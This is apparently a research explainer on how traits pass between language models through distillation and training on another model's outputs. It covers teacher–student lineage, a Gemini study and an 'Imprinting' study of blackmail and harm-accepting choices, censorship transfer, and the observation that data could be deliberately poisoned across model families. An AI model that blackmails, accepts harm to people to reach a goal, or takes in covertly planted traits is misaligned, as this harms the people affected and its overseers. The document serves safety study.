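Each student would need a control trained on number lists from Llama 3.1 8B without the preference. The last student is the most expensive, but it is necessary because it has had the same retraining without inheriting any weights. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't replace it because Meta cut that model from Llama 3.1 8B too.

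The model with fewer layers may be a poor test subject. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that it kept only 49% of the original performance on school mathematics problems, even after further fine-tuning. If it failed to pick up the preference, general damage from pruning could be the reason.

A version that needs less compute could use Pythia models, which already have reference points. Researchers could cut Pythia-410M by 10%, 30% and 60% and test each student before and after retraining. A median gain near the 35 points that Angela Tang and colleagues measured between copies of one model would suggest that a pruned student behaves like a copy of its parent. A gain near the 2 points they measured between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M would suggest that it behaves like any other model in the family. If the gain were small right after the cut and grew with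 retraining, imitation would be restoring the connection that pruning had broken.

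## Do small models distilled from a larger sibling's probabilities meet the condition?

Two models of different sizes don't meet the shared-initialization condition if the developer trained each from random weights, even when they have the same name, tokenizer and training data. Traits may still pass between them in these pipelines, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a preference could pass this way between different sizes of Pythia and between different versions of Qwen, with no shared weights.

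### Why two sizes can't start from the same weights

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the dimensions of three models with the same design and tokenizer.

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Channels | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 256,128 | 256,128 | 256,128 |
| Weights in the token table | 590 million | 918 million | 1,180 million |

The token table has one row per token and one column per channel. The 2B and 9B models have the same number of rows, but each row is 1,280 numbers longer in the 9B model. Gemma 2 also uses this table as its output layer, so the two models can't share the layer that produces their probabilities.

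Using the same random seed wouldn't give the two models the same initial weights, because the same stream of random numbers would fill tables of different shapes. The one-step theorem doesn't apply either, because there is no rule for matching the 9B model's 9.2 billion weights with the 2B model's 2.6 billion.

Two models with the same number of layers can still differ in shape. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 36 layers and the same number of attention heads for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. But the 8B model has about twice as many weights, so at least some of its weight tables must be larger.

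The exceptions are models that a developer derived from one another, for example by pruning. Gemma 3 also includes one distillation step that almost exactly meets the condition. To make versions for small devices, Google fine-tunes each model, typically for 5,000 steps, to work with its weights rounded to a few bits, using the probabilities of the same checkpoint before rounding as targets. But the student already has any trait in that checkpoint, so this step can transmit little that is new.

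### Who distills from a sibling, and how much of the probabilities they keep

In the table, "no cut stated" means that the developer describes matching the teacher's probabilities without mentioning any limit on the number of tokens.

| Students | Teacher | Stage | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | a larger model, apparently Gemma 2 27B for the 9B | pretraining and post-training | no cut stated |
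| Gemma 3, all sizes | not named | pretraining and post-training | 256 sampled tokens in pretraining |
| Gemma 4 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | post-training | no cut stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | pretraining | no cut stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | not named | not stated | cut to *k* tokens, *k* not given |

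Google used distillation in Gemma 2 because small models improve only slowly with more text. In a trial, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary text averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, while a 2B model trained on a 7B teacher's probabilities for the same number of tokens averaged 67.7. Google trained the 27B model without a teacher.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every model size had a teacher, including the largest, 27B. It doesn't name the pretraining teacher, which may therefore have been a Gemini model rather than a larger Gemma. Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, which would make distilling from Gemini easier but doesn't prove that it happened. In post-training, the models learned from what Google calls a large instruction-tuned teacher, which is also unnamed.

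Models that share a tokenizer may still have different numbers of outputs. The 4B version of Gemma 3 has 262,208 output slots, 64 more than the 1B version's vocabulary. One of the extra slots is a placeholder for images, and the other 63 have no token. To distill the 4B model into the 1B model, *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) rescales the teacher's probabilities over the tokens that both models have.

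It's unclear whether Google continued this practice with Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests distillation, but it never mentions a teacher.

Qwen3's small models learned from their larger siblings in two stages, which the Qwen Team calls strong-to-weak distillation. They first trained on text the teachers had written, both with and without visible reasoning. Then, in on-policy distillation, they trained to match the probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Qwen Team found that this worked much better than reinforcement learning for small models and was more efficient. The larger models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the students could pick up habits from training they never had themselves.

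Meta used an even larger teacher for Llama 4. According to its April 2025 announcement, Meta pretrained Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, with Behemoth as its teacher. Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion weights and was still in training. The loss combined Behemoth's probabilities with the actual next tokens, and the balance between the two changed during training.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that models of Flash size and below are trained by distillation, as in the 1.5 series. Google stores the teacher's probabilities for only *k* tokens at each position. Its documents for later Flash models are vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" without explaining whether that refers to weights, distillation or something else.

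If the teacher used during pretraining was a finished assistant with an unwanted trait, the student's base model could have the trait too, leaving no clean checkpoint to return to. Post-training distillation doesn't create this problem, because the student's base model already exists before distillation starts. Google doesn't disclose whether Gemma 3's pretraining teacher was a base model or a finished assistant.

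### What the probabilities reveal that the text hides

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and must continue the sentence "At dusk we walked back to the". The table compares an ordinary teacher with one biased toward owls. The last column gives the token proportions in text from either teacher after a filter deletes every sentence that ends in "owl".

| Next token | Ordinary teacher | Owl-loving teacher | Filtered text from either teacher |
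|---|---|---|---|
| house | 55% | 50% | 55.6% |
| car | 22% | 20% | 22.2% |
| river | 11% | 10% | 11.1% |
| tent | 11% | 10% | 11.1% |
| owl | 1% | 10% | 0% |

The student can learn almost nothing from a single sampled token about which teacher wrote it. The owl-loving teacher writes something other than "owl" 90% of the time, and the filter removes the other 10%. After filtering, the two teachers' texts have exactly the same proportions, so the student couldn't detect the preference even from a million such sentences.

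A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn the teacher's preference for owls directly from them. Suppose the student starts with the ordinary teacher's probabilities, which give "owl" a 0.01 chance of being the next word, while the owl-loving teacher gives it 0.10. Training changes each token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current one. If the student trains on the sampled word "house", the target for "owl" is 0 and the difference is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, so the student becomes less likely to write "owl". If it trains on the owl-loving teacher's probabilities for the same sentence, the difference is 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09, so it becomes more likely to write "owl".

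A text filter keeps "At dusk we walked back to the house" because the sentence is harmless, and it also keeps the 10% probability for "owl" at the last position. To block this route, the developer would have to filter the probabilities themselves.

In the example, the owl-loving teacher lowers the probabilities of the other four tokens by the same proportion, so filtering leaves no trace of the preference. In a real network, training on owls would also slightly change the balance between "house" and "car". Those accidental changes pass much more weakly between separately pretrained models.

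A difference in size between teacher and student therefore probably protects the student from much of the accidental signal, but it does little to block a preference that is plainly visible in the teacher's probabilities, as the animal names were in Tang and colleagues' test.

### Does keeping only a few tokens help?

Developers reduce the number of probabilities to save money, not for safety. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) explains that storing and moving a number for every token in a large vocabulary is expensive. At two bytes each, Gemma 3's 262,000 probabilities would take about half a megabyte for each token of training text. The 27B model's 14 trillion training tokens would require roughly 7 million terabytes.

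In the five-token example, the developer can hide the preference by keeping only the two most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%. Both teachers then give "house" 71.4% and "car" 28.6%. This works only because "owl" ranks below the top two. Keeping the ten most likely tokens would often have kept the animal words in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

For Gemma 3, Google samples 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities, rather than keeping the 256 most likely. It then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales those of the sampled tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01% might never make the top 256, but if the 256 draws are independent, it has about a 2.5% chance of being sampled. Doubling its probability to 0.02% raises that chance to about 5%. Over trillions of tokens, even a preference for a very unlikely word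 has some effect on the student's targets.

Tokens outside the cut still affect training. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that when their target probability is zero, training lowers any probability the student gives them. This could weaken a trait whose words usually fall below the cut. None of the sparse settings trained reliably in that project's preliminary runs, so the researchers used the full vocabulary.

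Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, had more success with small subsets of the vocabulary. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B using only the teacher's most likely 0.01% of tokens, about 15 out of 151,669. The student did no worse on a broad knowledge and reasoning test than one trained on the full vocabulary, although its probabilities across the full vocabulary were further from the teacher's. A 9B Nemotron student also matched full-vocabulary training when they kept 0.1% of tokens, but with smaller fractions it failed to write the marker that ends its reasoning.

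The Nemotron result suggests that a cut can remove one specific behavior. A cut might also remove an unwanted trait, but a developer can't assume it will. Benchmark scores are a poor check, because in the Qwen result they stayed level while the match to the teacher got worse.

The tokens to compare can also be chosen by the student's ranking instead of the teacher's. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the student write a continuation during mid-training and compares the two models on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step. If the teacher's top token ranks 17th for the student, that step doesn't score it directly. The teacher's preferences among the student's top 16 would still be passed on.

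### The Gemini traits that survived filtering

The most direct evidence about large siblings comes from a study of training on text. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published an informal update on why filtering fine-tuning data often fails to remove unwanted behavior. The team studied three traits that Gemini showed after fine-tuning alone and other models lacked.

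One was date confusion, in which Gemini's replies express doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers measured it with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026. Another was blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it. The third was negative emotion. To measure it, the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

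To separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original training data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

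Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's original answers. The results with Kimi's and GLM's answers followed the same pattern. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the answers. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

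The team next looked for which answers were responsible for the two behaviors. When they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. From the 10,000 prompts, the team then picked out 734 where one of the two answers mentioned a date and 540 where one involved role-play. The table shows how changing the answers to the date prompts affected date confusion, and how changing the answers to the role-play prompts affected blackmail.

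| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | absent |
| none, prompts dropped | Gemini's | almost unchanged |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5–7% of the prompts was enough to remove the trait, but deleting those prompts did almost nothing. Deleting them leaves more than 9,000 other Gemini answers in the data and gives the student no example of a different way to handle dates or role-play. The researchers say adjacent behavior "leaks in" to fill the gap. They couldn't tell whether it comes from milder examples of the trait or from a more general inference about what kind of assistant would write such answers.

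Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Almost every group of prompts the team tried affected it, including 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Those 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data, but using Gemini's responses for them and Olmo's for the rest still increased blackmail. The team suspects that the student picks up a general tendency to role-play, which leads to blackmail in the test.

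### Was it hidden transmission?

Google DeepMind's researchers count these results as evidence against hidden transmission, mainly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations. If the effect needs a shared initialization, it can't explain how traits passed between the two models. The researchers also note that the students didn't simply copy the teachers, since the teachers showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail.

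The second point is fairly weak, because copying was also uneven in the number-list experiments.

The argument from initialization is stronger, but outsiders can't fully check it. Google's model card for Flash and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) both describe their models as based on Gemini 3 Pro. If "based on" meant that training started from Pro's weights, teacher and student would have a common ancestor.

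Google seems to use the phrase more loosely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) applies it to a model built for cheap, fast tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes each later member of the Gemma 4 family as based on Gemma 4, and the family includes the 12B model, which Google trained from scratch. The researchers work at the company that built these models, so their statement that the initializations differ is better evidence than an undefined phrase on a model card.

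Even with different initializations, the two models may be more closely related than unrelated models would be. If Google trained Gemini 3 Flash the way it trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, the student had already spent much of its training imitating a larger Gemini's probabilities. In the digit experiments, this kind of imitation could create a connection between networks with different architectures. The same might happen between a large and a small Gemini, but nobody outside Google can test this without the weights.

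The comparison between teachers doesn't settle the matter either. Gemini's answers passed on Gemini's traits and the other teachers' answers didn't, which one would expect whether the meaning of the text carried the traits or a hidden signal passed only between related models. Training Olmo's base model on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers would help separate the two explanations. Date confusion would be the better trait to test, because the researchers think Olmo avoids blackmail mainly by failing to notice the opportunity.

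The strongest evidence for a visible cause is that the prompts that mattered most were about dates and role-play. There is no obvious reason why a signal unrelated to meaning would concentrate there. The effect was also large for only 10,000 examples, whereas known effects between separately pretrained models are usually small at that scale. Ordinary generalization from the text therefore probably explains most of what the team found, though a hidden signal could have contributed.

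None of this carries over directly to distillation from probabilities. The students in the study were trained only on the words Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, while a Flash model in production may also be trained on its teacher's probabilities for many other words at every position. Those probabilities could favor doubts about the date even in text that never mentions one. Replacing the answers to 734 prompts might then be less effective than in the study, because the original teacher would still supply the probabilities for everything else.

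## Do reasoning models distilled across families fall outside the condition?

Most reasoning models distilled across families fall outside the condition, because the teacher and the student come from separately pretrained models. But a developer could easily miss the exceptions, since many projects reuse the same reasoning datasets and a dataset's name rarely shows which model generated the answers. A student outside the condition can still be unsafe. In experiments from 2026, students picked up harmful tendencies from teachers in other families, in one case through correct answers to science questions.

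These pipelines mostly use hard-label distillation on a reasoning model's full written solutions, known as traces. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach widely adopted.

### The six students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six small reasoning models alongside R1. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 804,745 samples it had collected for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the model each one started from.

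| Student | Starts from |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The model that wrote the reasoning samples descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base. None of the six students shares that base, so they all fall outside the condition. The last student started from a finished chat model, so it already had any traits it got from Meta's post-training.

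The amount of data is a reason for some caution. DeepSeek trained each student for two to three passes over its dataset, roughly 9 to 13 billion tokens in total. Feng and colleagues detected transfer from Qwen to Llama with a million short number lists, and DeepSeek's dataset has nearly as many examples, each far longer. A faint signal between unrelated models could therefore have a measurable effect here, though nobody seems to have looked for it.

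### The models that wrote Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3 Think learned to reason mainly from two other companies' models. Ettinger and colleagues used Alibaba's QwQ-32B to write the answers to most of the mathematics, programming and science questions and to prompts with precise instructions. DeepSeek's R1 answered chat, safety, multilingual and a few other prompts. Based on dataset sizes, QwQ-32B wrote about 78% of the 2.27 million training examples for the 7B model and R1 about 12%. Most of the rest came from two existing collections.

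The Allen Institute pretrained Olmo's base models itself, so neither teacher shares a checkpoint with them. To filter out visible signs of where the answers came from, Ettinger and colleagues also removed examples that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters, or reflected Chinese political values in the reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs for the next stage because further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3-32B made the model worse. In each pair, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The researchers filtered only the preferred answers for mentions of other developers.

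Training on such pairs teaches Olmo what distinguishes the two answers, so a habit that both Qwen models have should largely cancel out. A habit that only the larger Qwen model has could pass to Olmo along with that model's better reasoning.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Developers don't always disclose their teacher models. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of using wide-scale distillation to improve its own models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, had already made a similar accusation. Hours later, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s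 Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims.

Even if OpenAI's accusation is true, Moonshot's models probably fall outside the condition. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so a rival can train on their answers but can't start from their weights. The accusation matters more for tracing where a trait came from. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on Kimi K3's answers, so if K3 had learned from an OpenAI model, a visible habit could have passed through three separately pretrained families. NVIDIA's records would cover only the step from K3 to Nemotron.

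A developer can also train on a rival's outputs without meaning to. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not include these answers intentionally, but that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

Microsoft (2026) avoided distillation for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It argues that imitation produces intelligence faster but makes the resulting model less steerable, which is a different concern from hidden traits.

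### How a pipeline can share a base unnoticed

QwQ-32B shares a pretrained checkpoint with many possible students, though not with Olmo. Alibaba's model card lists its base as Qwen2.5-32B, one of the most popular starting points for open reasoning models. Anyone who fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on QwQ's traces therefore has a teacher and student from the same checkpoint, even though their names suggest separate models.

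A team at the University of California, Berkeley released an early example, Sky-T1, in January 2025. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 examples whose reasoning came from a preview version of QwQ. They kept the solutions that passed a correctness check and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the traces in a tidier format.

```
Qwen2.5-32B
 ├─ QwQ-32B-Preview (wrote the traces for Sky-T1)
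 ├─ QwQ-32B (wrote most of Olmo 3's traces)
 ├─ R1-Distill-Qwen-32B
 └─ Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct
      └─ Sky-T1
```

Sky-T1 and its teacher, QwQ, shared all of their pretraining and differed only in their later training. Hidden transmission should weaken gradually in that situation rather than disappear. The team had no particular reason to worry about this, since researchers reported the effect only later that year. No one has published a test of whether Sky-T1 acquired anything from QwQ besides reasoning.

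We can't classify a dataset as inside or outside the condition without knowing the student. A newer example is Olmo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute has published. If a developer fine-tunes Llama on the reasoning examples, no teacher shares the student's base, but if the developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B, the main teacher does. Similarly, training a Qwen3-32B model on the preference pairs teaches it to prefer answers from a model with the same lineage.

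Dataset names make this harder to notice because they often refer to the prompts. For instance, the "WildChat" examples in Olmo's data pair prompts that people wrote to chatbots with answers that R1 wrote.

A developer could also make the opposite mistake and assume that two models share a base when they don't. OpenThinker3-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained on QwQ-32B's traces. Both models derive from Qwen2.5, but from different sizes that Alibaba pretrained separately. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on number lists did not transfer a preference for cats between different sizes of Qwen2.5.

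### Science answers that change a student's choices

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides the best evidence that a student outside the condition can still acquire a harmful trait. Tang and Yen made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept a risk of human harm to reach a goal, and the other less willing. They trained both teachers on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending at a decision, but with opposite continuations.

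Tang and Yen tested the models on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The teachers' scores on knowledge tests and their willingness to answer harmful requests did not change significantly.

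The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so each student trained on correct solutions to the same questions. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm afterward.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original Qwen3-32B as teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the opposed teachers |
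|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The opposed teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of their difference reached the students. However, the gap is between two extremes. Students of the harm-accepting teacher scored about 15 to 17 points lower on harm avoidance than students of the original Qwen3-32B.

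Neither student shares a pretrained checkpoint with the teachers. Granite is the clearer example of distillation across families because it comes from IBM, while Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company and may share much of their training data.

The strength of the effect varied across students and teachers. A third student, Ministral-8B, shifted in the same directions but by less. Tang and Yen also repeated the experiment with teachers based on Mistral Small, which differed from each other by 26.8 points, and found weaker and less regular transfer. Granite hardly changed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

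The trait also stayed fairly specific. Students of the harm-accepting teachers were not consistently more willing to answer harmful requests. But in another test, where the safe way of doing a task keeps failing, they more often chose a tool with an openly harmful name.

Preference training for safety reduced the problem but did not remove it. After this training, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of scenarios, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original Qwen3-32B. For the Granite students, the figures were 65.5% and 72.5%. Fine-tuning on example safety answers instead lowered harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in all four students.

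### What in the answers carried the trait?

Tang and Yen found that divergence tokens, where the two teachers' next-token choices differ, made up about 2% of each teacher's text and were often ordinary words. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's text and in none of its occurrences in the harm-avoiding teacher's text.

Leaving the divergence tokens out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 in Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens had little effect in Qwen2.5 and slightly widened the gap in Granite. So the divergence tokens carried a disproportionate share of the signal, but a smaller share than in Schrodi and colleagues' number lists.

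Tang and Yen also had each of the three untrained students rewrite the answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided more harm. For the Granite students, the gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 14.7 with Ministral and 7.3 with Granite itself. A rewriting step like Sky-T1's therefore won't reliably remove a trait.

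On-policy distillation also transmitted the trait, though the gaps were only 7.4 points in Qwen2.5 and 9.1 in Granite. In Askin and colleagues' experiments between copies of one model, by contrast, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than text did. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the missing shared base.

"Imprinting" can't show how much a shared base would have added. None of the students started from Qwen3-32B's own checkpoint, so there is no shared-initialization student to compare them with.

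### Blackmail and censorship across families

An open replication of Google DeepMind's study of inherited Gemini traits used students from different model families than their teachers, to avoid the uncertainty about related checkpoints. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts sampled to match Olmo 3's reasoning data, and the students trained on those answers with LoRA.

One teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed almost every time in a contrived scenario that gives a model a conflicting goal and compromising information about an employee. The student, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 7 of 150 attempts (about 5%) before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 (26%) afterward. The rate after training ranged from 21% to 31% across three training runs.

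The same answers did not teach a Qwen base model to blackmail, so the transfer depended on the student. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play had no effect, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's cut the blackmail rate to 8.7%. Google DeepMind had found the same pattern in Gemini.

A second experiment tested political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Llama-3.2-3B denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to the general prompts.

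That 35% came after a filter had removed every example it flagged as sensitive in relation to China, only 4 of the 20,000. Ettinger and colleagues' filter for Chinese political values targeted the same kind of visible content. The 35% result suggests that such a filter could miss most of what matters, although it doesn't show that Olmo acquired any censorship.

Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from a Gemma model lowered the rate to about 5%. As with blackmail, adding better examples worked where deletion had not. The cause remains unclear, but the habit may be passed on through ordinary answers about politics in general.

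In a third experiment, a Qwen base model picked up Gemma 3's negative emotion. The replication also tested whether the Qwen model was negative only because it identified itself as Gemma. With every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google removed from the training data, the model no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as negative.

### The log-linearity account

The one-step theorem doesn't cover transfer between families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a mechanism that needs only similar internal representations. It starts from an approximation that holds fairly well in language models:

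log *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) ≈ ψ(*s*) · φ(*x*, *y*)

The left side is the log-probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* under system prompt *s*. The right side is the inner product of ψ, a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and φ, a list that depends only on the question and answer. The account is called log-linear because, for a fixed prompt, the log-probability is a linear function of φ.

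Now take two possible answers to one question, *y*<sup>+</sup> and *y*<sup>−</sup>. Suppose a system prompt *s*\* tells the model to flatter people. It changes the model's preference for the first answer over the second by about

[ψ(*s*\*) − ψ(none)] · [φ(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>) − φ(*x*, *y*<sup>−</sup>)]

The first bracket is the direction in which the prompt pushes the model, and the second is the difference between the answers. If the model favors the first answer by 2.0 without the prompt and 2.3 with it, the change is 0.3. The two answers might be about gardening and contain no flattery, since the change shows only that their difference lines up slightly with the direction of flattery.

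Preference training on this pair moves the model's internal state slightly along the second bracket, and so slightly toward flattery. A single pair makes almost no difference, but many small pushes in a consistent direction add up. Suppose each pair moves the model 0.01 toward the trait and 0.1 in an unrelated direction that varies at random. After 10,000 pairs, the pushes toward the trait total 100, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

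This can work in a different model only if the student represents answers in roughly the same arrangement as the teacher. Separately pretrained models plausibly do so for ordinary prose, since they learn from similar text. Their arrangements are much less likely to match for arbitrary numbers, which would fit the weak transfer through number lists.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the account by having a teacher select examples from an existing preference dataset, so the teacher wrote none of the text. Students trained on these examples behaved more as if they had been given the teacher's system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the test with sycophancy and misalignment. Every student model tested showed more of the targeted trait than both the untrained model and a student trained on randomly chosen examples.

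Deliberate selection makes transmission easier because every chosen example pushes the student in the same direction. Ordinary distillation also selects, but more weakly, because a teacher with a trait writes some answers more often than it would without the trait. The account could therefore plausibly explain "Imprinting", but Tang and Yen did not test it.

MIT lecture notes on this account add that the data may amplify tendencies the student already had rather than convey anything new. That could help explain why transfer varies so much between students. It also means that someone could deliberately poison data for models in other families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing on opinions of people and places this way through normal-looking text.

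### Are these effects semantic?

Transfer across families is evidence that meaning is involved, at least in a broad sense, because purely accidental links should rarely match between separately pretrained models. The importance of role-play answers for blackmail is further evidence. So is the trait's survival in "Imprinting" after paraphrasing, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.

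*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* adds some support. Its method searches for a plain-language system prompt that makes the preference data as predictable as possible, and it could detect the hidden traits even when the student differed from the teacher. If a few words can account for what a dataset teaches, the dataset is presumably related to their meaning.

Nobody has identified the meaning in the examples. A correct solution to a physics problem contains no obvious attitude to human safety, and the divergence tokens in "Imprinting" included words like "spread" and "held". A careful reader would not object to them. A filter could also miss real but faint associations, such as a passage about rain and chips making a model slightly more likely to mention London.

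Part of the disagreement is over what "semantic" means. Most of these effects are not semantic if the word means that a person could recognize the trait in the text, but they probably are if it means that many models associate the text with the trait. Log-linearity doesn't settle this, because the shared arrangement it relies on could reflect either meaning or statistical patterns of writing that models share.

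Two separately pretrained models may also share such habits because both learned from the same third model. DeepSeek's admission about web pages containing OpenAI's answers shows how this could happen unintentionally. A signal that looks arbitrary to people could then still pass from one family to another.

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by adding two students to the design of "Imprinting", one built on Qwen3-32B's own checkpoint and one of similar size from another family. If the Qwen student picked up much more of the trait than the other, a model-specific signal would be adding to whatever both students could learn from the answers. The teachers could also write number lists. If the trait reached Granite through science answers but not through numbers, that would favor an explanation based on meaning.

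## How can one tell whether two models share a base when nobody says?

Anyone who can download both models' weights can usually tell whether the models share a base, often with very high statistical confidence. This is much harder when one of the models is available only through a chat window, because models can write alike without sharing any weights.

### Comparing the weights

The quickest check is to compare configuration files, which list a model's number of layers, channels and attention heads. A match is weak evidence because developers often copy a popular design. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models that shared the Llama 7B architecture but came from six separate pretraining runs. A mismatch doesn't rule out a relationship, since pruning and upcycling change the configuration. A shared tokenizer is equally weak evidence,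 and a different one doesn't rule out a relationship, since a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

Measuring the distance between two sets of weights is more informative, but there is no obvious cutoff for "close". In earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones.

One way to tell is a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. A student that started from its own random weights counts as independent even if it trained on the other model's outputs, so the test distinguishes shared weights from imitation.

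The test relies on the numbering of neurons. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, but training doesn't reshuffle them, so neuron 17 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles neuron 17 in the original. In two models with separate random starts, neuron 17 in one has no reason to resemble neuron 17 in the other more than any other neuron, even if both trained on the same data. The test has five steps:

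1. Take the same layer from both models and list each neuron's incoming weights.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the paired neurons' numbers, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*h*(*h*² − 1)], where *h* is the number of neurons and *d* is the difference between the two numbers in a pair.
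5. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all layers.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model pair with neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the other, every *d* is zero and *r* = 1. If they pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead, the squared values of *d* add up to 10 and *r* = 0. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

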